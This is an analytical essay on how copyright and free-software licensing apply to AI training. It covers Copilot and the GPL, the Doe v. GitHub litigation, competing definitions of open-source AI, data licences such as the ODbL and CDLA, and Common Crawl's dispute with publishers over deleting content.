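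Suppose a company sells a closed-source program containing Copilot's version of the function. Nobody owns the method or the formula. Before comparing programs, American courts usually exclude whatever is dictated by function or efficiency, which here would leave some names, some choices about the order of steps, and the comments. The company could argue that this is too little to matter in a large program. If it lost, it would have to license the entire program under the GPL or remove the function. Almost any company would remove it and have a programmer write a new version of the same method, and the GPL would not apply to that version.

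The claim over output is therefore legally sound but may achieve little for short functions. It matters more when an assistant reproduces long, original code. GitHub said in 2021 that about 0.1 percent of Copilot's suggestions might contain verbatim snippets from the training set. At that rate, a programmer who saw 200 suggestions a day would see one such snippet about once a week. Rothchild and Rothchild, in *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories*, point out that the figure leaves out near-copies with changed variable names and verbatim copying that GitHub considered unimportant.

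Independent tests also found that copying was uncommon but did occur. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) found that models could write functions that substantially overlapped with GPL code, and that ChatGPT could repeat small portions of GPL files when given only the filename. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that at most 3.35 percent of ChatGPT's answers potentially violated a copyleft licence, and that giving it more context made close matches more likely. Both studies tested models that are now old and measured similarity, which is not the same as infringement.

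### How the free software bodies answered Copilot

On 28 July 2021 the FSF invited papers on Copilot and offered $500 for each one it published. The announcement, *FSF-funded call for white papers on philosophical and legal questions around Copilot* (Robertson, 2021), already called the service "unacceptable and unjust" because it required non-free software and did its users' computing on somebody else's server. But the foundation treated the copyright questions as open, asking whether training was fair use and how a programmer could discover that Copilot had copied GPL code. It also asked whether a trained model is like a compiled program, or like source code because users can modify it by training it further.

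The foundation published its selection in February 2022. The paper by John Rothchild, a law professor, and Daniel Rothchild, a doctoral student in computer science, concluded that Copilot and its customers probably did not infringe copyright, because training had a different purpose from the original code and Copilot's snippets were mostly short and rarely verbatim. It added that GitHub's terms of service might also have given GitHub permission, because they let the company copy and analyse uploaded code and show it to other users.

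The paper's weakest argument is the one based on the terms of service. The Rothchilds partly concede this, since a court might decide that users had agreed to a search index but not to Copilot. The argument also fails for code uploaded by someone other than its author, because uploaders cannot grant rights they don't hold. Robertson notes that many developers who avoid GitHub have their work mirrored there by others. On fair use, the Rothchilds anticipated the reasoning that Judge Alsup later applied to books. They stress that they are not absolving GitHub of wrongdoing, and they do not consider whether Copilot might violate free software licences without infringing copyright.

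The Conservancy was more combative. Kühn argued that fair use is a defence, so the burden of proof was on GitHub, not on activists. He also asked why Microsoft had not trained Copilot on its own Office code if training raised no licensing concerns. GitHub did not have to answer, because nobody had sued it yet.

In June 2022, a week after GitHub began selling Copilot, the Conservancy called on all free software developers to leave the site. In *Give Up GitHub*, Kühn and Gingerich (2022) said that GitHub, after a year, had refused to discuss the legal basis for its fair use claim, why the training set left out Microsoft's own code, and which projects it included. The Conservancy stopped using GitHub and would no longer accept new member projects without a long-term plan to leave, but it did not force existing members to move.

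The campaign had little leverage over model training. A project that leaves GitHub loses visibility and contributors, and people can still mirror or crawl any public copy of its code. Four years later, a federal appeals court still described GitHub as the world's largest host of open-source software.

By 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy had softened its advice. In 2022 Kühn told programmers who wanted to avoid infringement to "simply avoid Copilot". According to the Conservancy's *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026), a committee formed in November 2025 concluded that bans alone were no longer a good strategy. In June 2026 the Conservancy published the resulting *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*. It defends projects and people who refuse these tools, and asks contributors who use them to disclose the system and version. But it accepts even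 proprietary assistants as a "strategic compromise" when they can greatly speed up work on free software.

The recommendations treat the licensing consequences of training as undecided and focus on what a programmer gives the tool. Someone who gives an assistant a GPL project's code and asks for a patch must license the changes under the project's terms. For new work, the advice is "Copyleft Everything".

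That advice is incomplete, because a copyleft licence works only if somebody owns a copyright in the code. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), from the FSF's European sister organisation, FSFE, explains that only a natural person can be an author, with partial exceptions in the United Kingdom and Ireland. If a model wrote a program with little human involvement, the program may be in the public domain, in which case a GPL notice on it would bind nobody.

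The FSF has kept to its original goal. In 2026 it received a notice from the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement, because the pirated books included a biography of Richard Stallman whose copyright it holds. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* describes its unusual response. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes the foundation as saying that the right thing to do was to give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the source code. The settlement pays rightsholders but does not provide for any such release.

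### *Doe v. GitHub*

In November 2022 a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in a proposed class action. Their main claim concerned missing notices, under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). That section forbids intentionally removing or altering an author's name, copyright notice or licence terms while knowing, or having reason to know, that this will enable or conceal infringement. The programmers did not claim ordinary copyright infringement, to which fair use would have been the obvious defence. The notice claim could have helped far more programmers than those who use copyleft, because even permissive licences such as MIT usually require the notice to stay with the code.

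Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* records that Judge Jon Tigar dismissed several claims in May 2023, including fraud and interference with contracts. In June 2024 he also dismissed the claim over notices because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. He allowed an immediate appeal that September. Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called it one of the first such appeals about AI.

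The programmers lost again on 16 September 2026, in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). Judge Eric Miller accepted that they could sue because they faced a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code. But he held that Copilot does not remove notices from existing copies, and instead creates "new works that never contained that information".

The ruling makes liability depend on how the code was produced. A programmer who copies a file and deletes the notice at the top has removed the notice, but a model that generates the same lines has not, although the complaint included examples that were "essentially verbatim". The court left some room for later cases. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported GitHub's side, acknowledges that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice.

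The programmers also argued that the companies had removed notices while preparing the training data. This was probably their stronger argument, since Kühn reports that GitHub said it had removed the GPL's text from the training set. The court refused to consider it because the programmers had not made clear early enough that they were pursuing it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. Another plaintiff could still raise it, but would have to connect the removal to an infringement, which will be hard wherever courts consider training fair use.

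The Authors Guild and publishers backed the programmers in the case, while the EFF, usually an ally of free software, backed dismissal. The EFF's *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) welcomed the ruling as a win for internet users and programmers. The EFF had been concerned that a narrow rule against removing credit would become a new source of liability for any work that resembled an earlier one. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the ruling the next day against music publishers.

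Two claims for breach of contract remain in Judge Tigar's court because they were not part of the appeal. They directly concern the open-source licences. Fair use is not a defence to breach of contract, but the companies can argue that federal copyright law overrides a contract claim that only repeats a copyright claim.

### Licences that restrict training

Some programmers have tried to set terms for AI training in the licence. The README file of Remind, a calendar program licensed under version 2 of the GPL, states that nobody may train an AI model on its code unless all of the model's output is released under the same licence.

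In February 2026 Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped draft version 3 of the GPL, posting as rfontana (2026) in *Is it free software?* on the Linux news site LWN, said he was inclined to think that the statement made the licence non-free. He said it might also conflict with the GPL. Version 2 of the GPL forbids distributors to impose further restrictions on recipients.

The objection rests on a rule much older than code-writing models. The FSF's definition of free software starts with the freedom to run a program for any purpose (freedom 0) and the freedom to study and change it (freedom 1). The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, also rejects any licence that restricts use in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. The rule is practical because a large program may contain hundreds of components by different authors, and if each author could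 forbid a different use, a company would have to check every ban before running the program. Other participants in the LWN discussion argued that training is a way of studying code, so banning it would also violate freedom 1.

Supporters of restrictions reply that a person studying a program is not comparable to a model. One participant said language models, unlike people, cannot be relied on to obey copyright law by themselves. Supporters can also point out that copyleft itself restricts what people do with code to keep later versions free. Remind's author, dskoll (2026), did not want the program to be non-free, but objected to "copyleft washing", in which GPL code passes through a model and comes out without its licence.

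A condition that keeps results free is easier to reconcile with copyleft than a ban on training, but Remind's version covers too much. It would put even unrelated output, such as poems and recipes, under the GPL because the model had processed Remind, a calendar program. The ordinary GPL already applies to output that copies Remind. Copyright gives the author no control over any other output, so the author would need a contract that the model's developer had accepted. The clause therefore mainly expresses disapproval, which dskoll said was part of its purpose.

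Other attempts have the same limit. Lifeboat's *Researchers propose ‘copyleft’ rules for generative AI* (2026) reports an academic proposal to extend copyleft to AI models, but any such licence would bind only developers who needed permission to train. In November 2026 Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's computers, announced a move from the permissive MIT licence to the GPL after finding what Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) calls AI-assisted "license laundering". The GPL will not keep the project's code out of training sets, but it gives the project a stronger claim against someone who feeds a file to a model and publishes a lightly rewritten version as closed software.

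### Filters, references and excluded code

The makers of coding assistants responded mainly to the risk of copied output, which worried their paying customers. *Copyright in Generative Deep Learning* (2021) noted that GitHub and OpenAI were already building a tracker for repeated code. In 2022 GitHub introduced an optional filter that compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with public code on GitHub and hides matches. A later feature can show the match instead, with links to the projects that contain it and their licences. Since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output if they use its filters.

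Kühn and Gingerich contrasted Copilot with Amazon's CodeWhisperer, which had references built in from its launch, the same month as that of Copilot's paid version. Early reports said CodeWhisperer would provide credit and licence information for its suggestions, but Kühn and Gingerich had not checked whether it met the licences' terms.

These tools help a programmer who wants to comply, but they compare text and cannot establish who wrote it first. For Q_rsqrt, a list of matches could include many projects that had copied the function under the wrong licence. Near-copies are harder to find, and the Rothchilds warned that searching a vast training set for code with changed variable names is computationally difficult.

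Some developers left copyleft code out of training. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) examined popular code models and found that only InCoder's developers had tried to exclude it. The developers of some later models, such as StarCoder2, also did so. Codeium, a rival to Copilot, said that it did not train on GPL code either. OSnews objected that permissive licences still require a copyright notice, so a company that avoids the GPL may still owe credit for any code its assistant copies. Exclusion keeps copyleft authors' code out of the model, but it gives the developer no reason to release anything in return, which those authors also wanted.

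## Definitions of open AI and the dispute over training data

Programmers who want AI developers to give something back can also use the names "free software" and "open source" as leverage. Companies like to apply these names to their models, and the organizations that define the names can object even if they own none of the works a model was trained on. But no developer has agreed to follow the definitions, so they matter only when others act on them.

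### How a name can govern

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of programs. In the 1990s it declined to distribute the KDE desktop because KDE depended on Qt, a toolkit whose licence conflicted with the GPL. Qt's maker had no contract with Debian, but it wanted free software developers to use Qt, and in 2000 it released Qt under the GPL. *Re: General Resolution* (2025), a message in Debian's debate about AI, concludes that "there are battles we can win" after recalling Debian's part in that change.

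Debian had leverage because it controls its own archive. The OSI has no archive and no trademark in the phrase "open source", so it can't sue a company for misusing the term. Its influence depends on others giving open-source software some advantage. A city's tender may ask for it, for example, or a law may exempt it from some duty. The EU's AI Act has an exemption for models released under a free and open-source licence. In 2024 California was considering SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. According to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community*, Mozilla, the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the nonprofit lab EleutherAI urged the bill's sponsor to work with the OSI on a precise definition of open-source AI.

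The Open Source Initiative (OSI) did not yet have a definition of open-source AI. Its Open Source Definition, written for programs, requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. A trained model has no obvious equivalent, since nobody edits billions of parameters (also called weights) by hand.

### The Open Source AI Definition

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must provide three components.

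*Parameters* must come under OSI-approved terms. The OSI chose the word "terms" over "licences" because courts have not settled whether copyright protects parameters.

*Code* means all the source code used to train and run the system, including the training settings and the programs that filtered the data. It needs an OSI-approved licence.

*Data information* must be detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The developer has to describe all the training data, including where it came from and how people selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list any training data that is publicly available or available from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

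The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes:

- Open data is data that anyone may copy, change and pass on, such as Wikipedia's text.
- Public data is data that anyone can inspect for as long as it stays online.
- Obtainable data is data that others can get, perhaps by buying it.
- Unshareable data includes patients' records. The developer must describe it closely enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

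According to the answers, developers must share open data, and "all legally shareable data" is among the things needed to modify a system. The definition requires only a list of such data and where to find it, so a developer can meet its wording without publishing any data. The list would still be useful to stewards, because a developer who trained on Wikipedia would have to disclose that, which few companies now do in any detail.

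The OSI does not require the data, mainly because it holds that training data is not source code. People usually modify a model by training its existing parameters further on new examples, which they can do without the original data. Volunteers who compared the components for the OSI judged the training and data-processing code more important than the data for modifying a system.

Version 1.0 of the OSI's definition was still current in August 2026. The OSI reviews legal documents but does not certify models, although its volunteers tested the definition on some. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, and Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* argues that a standard for open AI needs a compliance process for individual systems as well as for licences. Without one, outsiders can see that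 a developer has described its data but have no good way to tell whether the description is complete.

### Stricter and looser standards

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) would require a free machine learning application to come with its training data. Its *Free Software Supporter* (2024) reported a preliminary position that the data and related scripts, like the software, should respect the four freedoms. In February 2025 two FSF staff members gave more detail in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, saying that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch, not just train it further. They described the criteria as a work in progress with no deadline. In April 2026 the foundation rejected "Responsible AI" licences, which ban a list of harmful uses, and repeated the call for complete training inputs that it had earlier made to Anthropic, according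 to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*.

The FSF accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold personal medical data, according to a passage quoted in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a thread on the OSI's forum. It would call an application trained on that data nonfree, but says using it "could be ethically excusable".

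Debian had to decide which models to include in "main", the part of its archive that makes up the official system. In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou made a proposal, recorded in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), that would have kept out any model that came without its original training data or training program, even under a free licence. Zhou argued that somebody who gathers substitute data from a description has made "a mimic of the original work" rather than reproduced it. According to an appendix to the proposal, a model might meet the OSI's definition and still fail this test.

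Thorsten Glaser's *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025) went further by requiring developers to honour the licences of all works used in training. Other participants worried about the cost of hosting the raw data.

GNU Backgammon, an older program that plays using a small neural network, also complicated the discussion, because a rule written with language models in mind could easily have applied to it. Stefano Zacchiroli (2025), a former Debian project leader, found that its training program was reportedly available under the GPL and its training data was reportedly available without a licence. He thought the data was very likely not copyrightable, in which case it would not need one.

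Zhou withdrew the proposal in May, writing that the community was "underprepared" to vote. Allbery (2025), in *Re: withdrawing Proposal A*, agreed, saying that he and others had not thought the matter through as well as they had believed. In August 2026, Debian voted on contributors' use of AI tools (*General Resolution*, 2026). Slashdot's *Debian Decides* reports that the project chose to allow responsible use. The vote did not decide which models Debian may ship.

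*The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), published by the Linux Foundation's AI branch, LF AI & Data, lists 17 components of a model release and sorts releases into three classes by how open they are. Only the highest, Class I, requires developers to release the training data, which can be under any licence or none. Developers can score their own models with an online tool.

| Standard | Training data | Code | Weights |
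|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Full description, with lists of public and obtainable data | All code for data processing, training and running, under OSI-approved licences | OSI-approved terms |
| FSF's preliminary criteria | All of it, with the four freedoms | Free software, including training scripts | Trained model, with the four freedoms |
| Debian proposal (withdrawn) | The original data | The original training program | Licence that meets Debian's guidelines |
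| MOF Class III | Summary only | Model architecture | Open licence |
| MOF Class II | Summary, plus evaluation data | Adds training, evaluation and running code | Open licence |
| MOF Class I | All datasets, under any licence or none | Adds data-processing code | Open licence, with checkpoints from during training |

### Muse Glimmer and OLMo

In August 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a home computer. In *Meta launches open AI model*, Davison (2026) describes this as "open sourcing the model weights". Meta used the Apache 2.0 licence, which the OSI approved long ago and which lets anyone use the weights for any purpose.

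Muse Glimmer could qualify for Class III of the Linux Foundation's framework if Meta supplied the architecture code and documents such as a data summary along with the weights. But weights alone do not meet the OSI's definition, which requires even "Open Source weights" to come with the data information and the code used to produce them. The model would also fail the FSF's criteria and the Debian proposal, because users have neither the training data nor the means to retrain it.

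The nonprofit research institute Ai2 released OLMo with its weights, training code, intermediate checkpoints and training data (a collection called Dolma). OLMo passed the OSI's trial and probably belongs in Class I.

OLMo would probably still fail the FSF's test. Most of Dolma consists of ordinary web pages, whose authors never gave anyone the freedom to change and redistribute them. Ai2 can license the collection, but it can't grant rights in other people's pages. The Debian proposal is harder to apply, though its wording seems to admit OLMo because the model comes with its data. But a reader's comment on LWN discusses an interpretation by the Debian developer Ian Jackson under which the data itself must be fit for "main", which would exclude OLMo. Glaser's version would exclude it as well, unless Ai2 had honoured the licence of every page. The strictest standards therefore exclude almost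 all models except the rare ones trained only on openly licensed or public-domain works.

### The argument over requiring data

A post in *Training data access*, another thread on the OSI's forum, estimated that requiring fully open data would disqualify "probably 99%" of existing models, and gave the example of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model used throughout computer vision. The OSI similarly argues that models trainable only on open data would occupy a tiny niche. Fair use or a mining exception may allow a developer to train on a newspaper article without allowing them to republish it in a dataset. Public-domain status also varies between countries. Requiring fully open data would therefore handicap open developers, while closed competitors could train on the same articles and publish nothing. The OSI also wants to leave room for medical AI and for Indigenous knowledge, which communities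 often share only under their own rules.

Yet the forum post that gave the 99 percent estimate also called letting developers hide their data "a historical mistake". The objection is mostly that people need the data to study and rebuild a model. Suppose a hospital's model often misses skin cancer in patients with dark skin. A description of the data could reveal that few training images showed dark skin, but only the images themselves would show whether doctors had also mislabelled some of them. If another hospital trained a new model on data from its own patients and got different results, nobody could be sure whether the difference came from the patients or from something missing from the description. Kühn, of the Software Freedom Conservancy, called the lack of a reproducibility requirement an "especially fatal oversight" in a piece that the Free Software Foundation carried in its newsletter.

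The OSI has the better argument on modifying models, because further training starts from the weights. Its position on studying them is weaker, since it describes open data in its own answers as the best way to let users study a system. The medical argument is also less persuasive than it first appears, because a hospital can publish a useful model without calling it open source, which is roughly what the FSF proposes. The hospital would lose only the benefits that buyers and lawmakers attach to the name. Most large language models are also trained mainly on text from the web, where developers' reasons for secrecy are usually legal or commercial. The OSI could have required developers to share data except where privacy law forbids it. In its answers, it instead allows them to withhold data that they cannot share "for explainable reasons", which is a much wider exception.

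The trial did little to test that exception, because all five models that passed had come with their training data or with tools for rebuilding it. Some models would therefore have qualified from the start under a rule requiring available data, whatever its licence, but far fewer would have qualified if the data also had to be free.

A grading system has no single cutoff, but a law or a tender usually needs one. The Open Source Initiative's checklist for reviewers therefore describes the organization's definition as a cutoff applied across the Linux Foundation's classes.

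### Meta's use of "open source"

Meta called Llama 2 open source when it released the model in 2023. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the OSI replied that the licence made the model available only "to some users under some conditions", and asked Meta to correct the claim, which Meta did not do. Mobile World Live's *Meta Platforms under fire over open source AI branding* relays an October 2024 Financial Times report in which OSI director Stefano Maffulli said that Google and Microsoft had stopped promoting their models as open source, but that talks with Meta had failed. Meta answered that existing definitions, written for software, did not cover the complexities of AI models.

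The OSI's complaint was about the licence, which that reply did not address. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the OSI said that Llama 3 could be judged without the new AI definition. The licence restricted what people could use the model for, and newer versions excluded people in the European Union.

By October 2026 Meta had changed its wording, but the restrictions remained. It called a much larger model "open-weight" throughout its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, reports that companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month need a separate licence. Users must accept a list of permitted uses and display "Built with Muse" on their products. The conditions also cover the model's outputs. Muse Spark Open therefore fails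 every standard in the table, including Class III, on its licence alone.

It's hard to credit the OSI with Meta's change of wording. "Open-weight" had become the industry's usual term by then, and competition may explain the Apache licence on Muse Glimmer just as well. Lambert argues that complicated licences are an unnecessary risk for labs trying to win users back. He also reports that almost nobody complies with branding conditions like Meta's, so the licences may not matter much in practice. The best evidence that the OSI influenced anyone is its own account of Google and Microsoft changing how they described their models. Neither company is reported to have released training data as a result.

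The EU AI Act excuses open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, which could have given companies a stronger reason to qualify as open source. Osborne (2025), a Linux Foundation researcher, asked which licences qualify in the presentation *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*. The Act's own test requires public weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training data. All providers, exempt or not, must publish a summary of their training data.

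The exemption also does not apply to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that frontier releases fall into this class. The developers of the most capable models therefore gain nothing from the exemption by opening them. A company with a smaller model such as Muse Glimmer might avoid some paperwork without releasing any of its data.

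## Open data licences, web crawls and community-controlled datasets

A developer who publishes training data has to choose a licence for it. Licences written for programs or prose fit data badly because copyright does not cover facts. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a publisher could copy the names and numbers in another company's telephone directory, since collecting them had taken work but no creativity. The names and positions of streets are also facts, so in the United States a share-alike condition that rests only on copyright might not bind someone who copies an entire map database.

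A 1996 European Union directive protects databases themselves, but not the individual facts in them. Anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them for 15 years.

### OpenStreetMap's licence

OpenStreetMap originally used a Creative Commons share-alike licence. In 2012 it moved to the Open Database License (ODbL), which a group called Open Data Commons wrote with OpenStreetMap's input. The ODbL relies on copyright, the European database right and contract, so that where one does not apply, another can.

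The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence and Legal FAQ* states that the foundation holds the database right, although volunteers keep the copyright in their contributions. The foundation therefore has its own claim against a company that breaks the licence, whereas the Wikimedia Foundation has no such claim for Wikipedia's text. The claim is weaker for newer data because the OpenStreetMap Foundation is registered in Britain, and British bodies have been unable to acquire the EU database right in new databases since 2021.

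The licence treats derivative databases and produced works differently. A *derivative database* is map data that somebody has corrected, adapted or extended. Anyone who shares one outside their own organisation must do so under the ODbL. A *produced work* is a finished item such as a printed map. Its maker can release it under any terms but must credit OpenStreetMap. If the item was made from a derivative database, recipients are also entitled to that database or, as the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Data License/Alteration Files* explains, to a file of the changes.

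A trained model is not obviously either of these. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licensing Working Group/Minutes/2019-04-11* (2019) noted that the foundation had never given formal guidance on training, and proposed treating training sets as derivative databases and models as produced works. The foundation's board adopted similar rules two years later in the *OpenStreetMap Attribution Guideline* (2021), which uses building outlines as its example.

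Suppose a company wants software that finds buildings in satellite photographs. It downloads the outlines of 50,000 buildings in Lagos from OpenStreetMap, adds 10,000 that its volunteers had missed, and matches them all to photographs of the city. The company trains a model on this set and runs it on photographs of Accra.

The 60,000 outlines form a derivative database, but the company has no obligations while it keeps them and the model to itself. If it publishes the model, it must credit OpenStreetMap in the documentation but does not have to share the model on open terms. The guideline's passage on models lists no other requirements for publication. However, if a model is a produced work, the general rule also applies, and the company has to offer the outlines, including its own 10,000, to anyone who receives the model. The licence does not cover the predicted outlines of Accra, and the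 company can sell them. But if the model has memorised its training set and the company uses it to recreate a substantial part of the Lagos data, the result would be a derivative database.

The company may keep the model closed but has to open the data, which is nearly the opposite of what copyleft would require for a model. It can also avoid opening the data by keeping the model on its own servers and selling only the predictions, which is how Copilot's operator avoids its duty under the GPL.

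The guideline has no formal legal weight, but a company that follows it has little reason to fear a claim from the foundation. The licence itself is unclear in some cases. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Data License/Trivial Transformations* warns that the licence borrows wording from the EU directive, which does not make clear when one database derives from another. The EU's mining exceptions also cover the database right, so a developer in Europe may be able to extract the outlines for training without relying on the licence. In that case the ODbL would matter mainly if the developer published the training set.

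A company cannot buy different terms, because the foundation has promised its contributors to use only a specific free licence and says it cannot make exceptions.

### The Linux Foundation's licences

Companies that pool data for machine learning usually want to know in advance that their models will carry no obligations. The Linux Foundation's *Community Data License Agreement* (CDLA, 2017) gives them that assurance through its definition of "Results", which means whatever someone obtains by computing on the data. The agreement came in two versions. Like copyleft, the Sharing version requires anyone who publishes the data or an enhanced copy to keep it under the same agreement, but the Linux Foundation explains that this rule does not cover Results. The Permissive version has no share-alike condition.

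Version 2.0 of the permissive *Community Data License Agreement* defines Results as "any outcome obtained by computational analysis" and names machine learning models as an example. Under the 2017 definition, Results could contain no more than a trivial amount of the original data. The new definition is simpler, but it no longer sets a limit for a model that can repeat its training data, while OpenStreetMap's guideline still has one.

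If the Lagos outlines had come under each of these licences, the company's duties would be as follows.

| What the company does | ODbL | CDLA Sharing 1.0 | CDLA Permissive 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the training set and model private | None | None | None |
| Publishes the training set | Credit; ODbL terms | Same agreement | Include the agreement's text |
| Publishes the model | Credit; probably an offer of the training set | None | None |
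| Sells predictions for Accra | None | None | None |

None of the three requires the company to share the model. The ODbL is the strictest and can complicate a project that mixes sources. Overture Maps, which Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and TomTom set up under the Linux Foundation in 2022, generally uses the permissive CDLA but must keep data derived from OpenStreetMap under the ODbL.

### Common Crawl's archive

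OpenStreetMap's volunteers could agree on a licence because they had made the map. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2007, has no right to license the pages it copies because other people made them. Its main decision was to give everyone the same copies.

In a post on its opt-out registry, Common Crawl (2025) says that it collects several billion new pages a month and has never charged for access. Its crawler, CCBot, usually takes only a sample of each site. Foppiano (2026) describes the files from the June 2026 crawl, which hold raw pages, extracted text and technical details about each page. Anyone can copy them from a public storage service or download them over the web. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for Mozilla (Baack, 2024), describes Common Crawl's policy of very light curation and its aim of giving small users the kind of data that big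 companies have.

Big companies also used Common Crawl's archive. The foundation estimates that it supplies 70 to 90 percent of the tokens (text fragments) in the training data of nearly all large language models. Common Crawl has an interest in a high estimate, but the New York Times, in its suit against OpenAI, also gave a large share for GPT-3, 60 percent.

Developers rarely train on Common Crawl's raw files. Many use a filtered version published by someone else, such as Google's C4, Hugging Face's FineWeb or one of more than 50 others. A developer can download FineWeb without dealing with Common Crawl or the websites in the dataset. If a newspaper blocks OpenAI's crawler but not Common Crawl's CCBot, its articles may therefore still end up in OpenAI's training data.

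Common Crawl's terms of use do little to limit AI training. An older version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* told users not to resell access or republish the data beyond what fair use allows. The current terms, quoted in the News Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), require users to cover the foundation's losses if anyone brings a claim over their use of the pages to train or run AI systems. The alliance, a trade body for publishers, reads this as an invitation to train. The clause looks more like ordinary self-protection, but in practice it permits training and leaves the legal risk with the developer.

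Website owners can opt out in two ways. They can add two lines to robots.txt that disallow CCBot, which the foundation says it obeys, but this does not affect pages it has already collected. They can also send a legal request. Since September 2025 the foundation has published a registry of these requests because many users of the archive did not know about them. The registry is in effect a preference signal that can help developers who want to exclude those sites, but the alliance complains that the page contains no instruction to do so.

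### The dispute over deletion

*The Atlantic* published Alex Reisner's investigation of Common Crawl on 4 November 2025. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes the investigation in detail.

Reisner found millions of paywalled articles in Common Crawl's archive. Many news sites send the full text to the reader's browser, then run a script that hides it from people without a subscription. CCBot never runs the script, so it stores the whole article. Reisner also found that Common Crawl had not deleted articles that publishers had asked it to remove. Its lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance in December 2024 that about half of the alliance's members' content was gone, and other publishers were told 50, then 70, then 80 percent. But according to the storage system's log, nobody had modified any of the content files since 2016.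 The search tool on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles. It gave similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains, and at least one publisher had relied on it to conclude that its articles had been deleted.

The foundation's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied lying to publishers and said that CCBot does not log in to sites or use any method meant to evade restrictions. He explained that the archive's file format is "immutable", so the foundation cannot edit old files without breaking them. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its search tools. He said those tools were never meant to confirm a deletion.

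The two accounts of paywalls are compatible. The publisher's server sends the text to any visitor, and a crawler that ignores a script has not bypassed an access control. The foundation's reply on deletion is much weaker. Hiding an address in an index does not remove the page from files that anyone can download, and a publisher told that half its content had been removed from "the data archive" could not have guessed that the foundation meant hidden index entries. The file format does not prevent deletion, because the foundation could replace an old file with a new one that omits the disputed pages. That would be slow and expensive with petabytes of data, and it would spoil the archive for researchers who need a fixed record. These are real difficulties, but the foundation should have told publishers about them at the start.

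In April 2026 the News Media Alliance wrote to Common Crawl, asking it to delete content on request and ban unauthorised AI use in its terms. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) counted 20 publishers behind the letter, including CNN and NBC. In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, wrote to demand that Common Crawl stop copying its members' articles, arguing that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Digital Content Next's lawyers are also examining whether Common Crawl's statements about removal amounted to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on Digital Content Next's letter. His *Q2 2026 Update* says the foundation is still refining the registry and helping to write a technical standard for preferences.

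Even if deletion succeeded, C4 and the other filtered versions would keep their copies. Baack had suggested an easier measure: requiring anyone who uses the archive to credit it, so that publishers could see which models might contain their work. Common Crawl could impose this by contract without owning any copyright, though the condition would also have to bind people who download the filtered versions. Skrenta told Reisner that he had read the suggestion and would not adopt it, saying, "We can't police that whole thing."

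### Datasets whose communities set the terms

Companies can crawl a newspaper's articles from the web, but they can't find thousands of hours of recorded speech there in a language that people seldom write online. To build speech recognition for a small language, they need its speakers' help.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, started Common Voice in 2017 to collect speech recordings. Volunteers read sentences aloud and check each other's recordings, and the collection covers well over 100 languages. Mozilla asks users not to try to identify the speakers, but otherwise releases the recordings under CC0, a Creative Commons tool that waives the owner's rights. Anyone may use them, including in commercial products sold to the volunteers.

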